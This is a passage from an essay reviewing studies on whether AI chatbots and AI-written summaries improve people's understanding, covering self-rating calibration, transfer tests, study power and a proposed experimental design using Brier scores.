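Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students at European universities, to one of four chatbots. One was a plain assistant. The other three worked as follows:

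- The "future-self explanations" chatbot answered questions but then asked users to explain the answer in their own words. It gave feedback and could ask them to try again.
- The contrastive chatbot presented counterarguments or tempting wrong alternatives, which users could then argue against.
- The chatbot with guided hints broke a problem into steps and released a hint or the solution only after the user had tried the current step.

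Participants spent six to eight minutes learning a university-level concept and ten to fifteen minutes on a puzzle about using a balance scale to find a coin. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question. A researcher marked the answers against a fixed scheme.

Users of the plain assistant scored lowest on understanding but still rated their own understanding highly. Guided hints produced the largest learning gains without a matching rise in frustration. People who were asked to explain the answer used more mental effort, and their ratings of their own understanding came closest to their scores.

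That last result fits Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people lower their ratings after trying to explain how something works. It also shows why agreement between ratings and scores is not enough, since someone who understands nothing and knows it has perfectly accurate self-ratings. An assistant that makes people aware of their ignorance is useful, but they still need help understanding the material, and the guided hints did better at that.

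With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more between any two chatbots, so the order of the four is uncertain, especially in the middle. Everyone used a chatbot, so the comparison also doesn't show whether a plain assistant is worse than reading the sources. The hints suit a puzzle, which has steps and a solution, much better than a subject on which the evidence is mixed.

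Other studies have also found that liking a tool or feeling engaged by it does not reliably show that someone has learned from it. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but scored lower on a test than students who used traditional methods. In *Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education*, medical students found a chatbot easier and more satisfying to use than their usual materials, but measures of depth and critical thinking did not improve significantly. One student complained that it could not "show how everything is related".

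The overall record of AI in teaching is better than these examples suggest. According to *The calculator analogy*, four meta-analyses from 2025 found moderate to large benefits for achievement and knowledge, and moderate benefits for higher-order reasoning. A more cautious meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, pooled 12 trials, with 955 students in total, of personalised learning aids based on language models. The average gain in theoretical knowledge was 0.53 standard deviations, enough to lift a typical student above about 70% of those without the aid.

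However, the trials varied so much that the effect in a new trial could plausibly fall anywhere from a loss of 0.81 standard deviations to a gain of 1.88, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. A learning aid that adapts to each student is also quite different from a finished report. These results show that language models can help people learn, but they are weak evidence about what people learn from reading a synthesis once.

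### Reading AI summaries or writing notes

*Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (Momeni and Hoeber, 2026) comes closer to how people use a synthesis in a longer project. In the study, 36 people researched an unfamiliar topic in two sessions a week apart, using a tool that searched a university library and Wikipedia and grouped the results they saved. At the end of the first session, one group received AI summaries of their saved sources, which they could correct, reorganise and check, while the other group wrote their own notes. In the second session, everyone continued searching and then wrote a short synthesis of the topic.

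People with the AI summaries got back into the task faster. Their syntheses covered a wider range of concepts, and they rated their own knowledge of the topic higher. People who had written notes made richer connections between concepts in their syntheses and felt more certain.

Both groups learned something useful, but the connections they made between ideas are better evidence of whether they understood. A reader of the school research could mention both extra sleep and new teachers without seeing that they are rival explanations. Writing notes makes people choose which ideas to connect, but a reader can accept the connections in a summary without working out why they hold.

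The AI group could correct and check what the model wrote, so the study can't show what happens when people simply receive a finished report, though they would probably make even fewer connections of their own. With 36 people, the study could also easily miss moderate differences or exaggerate the ones it found. And because people searched again before they wrote, the final test measures what they knew after both sessions, not what they remembered from the first.

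The four studies also disagree on whether AI help inflates people's sense of what they know. In Melumad and Yun's study, people who read summaries reported learning less than people who searched, while Yu and colleagues found no difference. The plain assistant's users rated their understanding highly despite low scores, and Momeni and Hoeber's AI group claimed more knowledge but less certainty. Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions. People asked "How much did you learn?" may think about effort and novelty, while those asked "How well do you understand this?" may think about how clear the subject now seems. A polished summary could make a subject seem clear while adding little that feels new.

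### What the tests leave out

Hills's most demanding condition for understanding is that a person can cope when the case changes. The imaginary research on school hours shows how different kinds of test relate to this condition. The larger studies in that research found that marks rose only where pupils slept longer.

| Test | Example question | What a good answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What happened to marks at Northfield? | Remembering the text |
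| Essay | Do later starts raise marks? Explain your answer. | Facts, connections between them, and the will to write them down |
| Transfer | A school starts an hour later, but its pupils also go to bed an hour later. What happens to marks? | Seeing that sleep is the reason, and applying it to a new school |
| Prediction | How likely are marks to rise in the next district that starts later? | Knowing the reason and judging how strong the evidence is |

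Someone who had read only about the two schools could answer the recall question perfectly and write a confident essay, but would probably get the transfer question wrong.

The lists of arguments in Yu and colleagues' study mostly test recall, although the reasoning score also tests some of what an essay would. The advice in Melumad and Yun's study and the syntheses in Momeni and Hoeber's are essays. Essays can show the connections a reader has made, but a reader can also copy a connection from a summary, and a marker can't easily tell. Eleftheriou and colleagues' open questions come closer to testing explanation. None of these measures mainly tests whether participants can apply an idea to a case they haven't seen.

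At least one study tests what readers learn. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* tracked students' eyes as they used a search engine, AI or both, then immediately tested near transfer, the ability to apply what they had learned to a similar new problem. This is the right kind of question, although an immediate test can't show whether the ability lasts.

Predictions are a useful test of understanding because they can be checked against what happens, so nobody has to decide what counts as insight. But chance affects every outcome. Marks might rise in the next district because the exam was easier, so a test would need predictions about many districts to distinguish understanding from luck.

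### A better test

A direct test would have experts and models write syntheses from the same sources, so that differences in what they found couldn't explain the result. Researchers would randomly assign people to read an expert's text, a model's text, the sources or nothing. The group that reads nothing would show how many questions people can answer from general knowledge.

The two texts should be the same length. The experts in the OpenScholar study often preferred answers that were more than twice as long as the human ones, and longer texts have more room for facts. But the length shouldn't be too short. *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* sketches the value of a synthesis of length L as:

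V(L) = R(L) · U(L) / C(L)

Shortening a text does little harm at first, because the attention needed to read it falls faster than the amount of source material a reader can reconstruct from it. Below some length, however, the text omits the conditions under which its claims hold, and readers can no longer act on it. A test that limited both texts to 200 words might find no difference between them because neither had room to mention sleep. Testing each subject at two lengths would show whether this had happened.

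People who know the sources but have seen neither text should write the transfer questions. Before the test, someone else should check whether either text answers any of them outright. A question answered in only one text would test recall in the group that read that text and transfer in the other group. Such questions could still count toward the recall score.

Readers should answer some questions right after reading and different ones a week later, without the text. The delay is needed because people may follow an explanation while it is fresh but soon forget it. Momeni and Hoeber note that retrieving something from memory strengthens it, so repeating the same questions would let the first test help people with the second.

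For each answer, readers should also give the probability that they are right. The Brier score combines confidence and accuracy in one number:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a reader's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A reader who gets 60% of the questions right and states 60% confidence every time scores 0.24. Another who also gets 60% right, but states 90% confidence when right and 30% when wrong, scores 0.04. Both readers' average confidence is about right, but only the second knows which answers to check. The researchers should report the share of right answers separately, because a reader who knows little and admits it can also score well.

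The test also needs many subjects, which matters more than having thousands of readers. With one subject, researchers learn whether one expert wrote a better text than one model did on that occasion. Imagine that the true gap between expert and model texts varies across subjects with a standard deviation of 0.3, measured in standard deviations of readers' scores. If n people read each text and there are T subjects, the standard error of the average gap is:

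√(0.3²/T + 2/(nT))

With 2,000 readers and one subject, the standard error is 0.30, so the study could miss a gap of half a standard deviation. Spreading the same readers over 20 subjects reduces it to 0.08.

Finally, the test should include both newcomers and people with some background, and the researchers should report each group's results separately. If Boyd is right about conceptual scaffolding, a synthesis could help one group but not the other, and an average could hide the difference.

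### Saved time and new readers

Even if a synthesis teaches less than a search does, it may leave readers time to study the subject further. It may also reach people who would otherwise read nothing. These points depend on different facts, and the evidence for the second is easier to think through.

Suppose searching would raise a person's score by w over reading nothing, and a synthesis would raise it by s. If a share p of the synthesis's readers would otherwise have searched, those readers change by s − w on average, and the rest gain s. The average change is:

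p(s − w) + (1 − p)s = s − pw

The synthesis therefore raises average understanding whenever s/w is greater than p. If it teaches 70% as much as a search, it helps on average as long as fewer than 70% of its readers would have searched. That seems likely for many casual questions but unlikely for students with an essay to write. The argument fails if s is negative, meaning the synthesis misleads people so badly that they would have been better off reading nothing.

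In almost all of the experiments above, every participant reads something, so the experiments estimate s − w and can't measure s alone. This is another reason to include a group that reads nothing.

The reply about saved time depends on how people use that time. In Melumad and Yun's experiment with links, most people did not open a single source, but they had no particular reason to care about the subject. Someone with a medical decision to make might behave differently. Momeni and Hoeber's participants still had work to do after the summaries helped them resume, and they kept searching. They ended up with wider knowledge but weaker connections within it, so further study after a summary may not fully make up for the work the summary spared them.

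Browsing records give mixed evidence on whether people visit a wider range of websites after adopting language models. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Search* that people who adopted the models visited a broader set of websites and increasingly combined the models with ordinary search. In a working paper described by UCLA Anderson Review, Nicolas Padilla and colleagues tracked the desktop browsing of more than a million Americans in 2022 and 2023. Searches eventually fell by more than 20% among people who adopted language models, and visits to smaller and education-related sites also fell, according to a summary from ARF, an advertising research organisation.

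The two studies differ on whether attention spreads out or concentrates on the largest sites. Padilla and colleagues' data cover only the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, so later habits could be different. Neither study measured what anyone learned, and a visit to a site is only weak evidence that the visitor studied it. Someone might open ten pages to check a synthesis, or open one and read it carefully for an hour.
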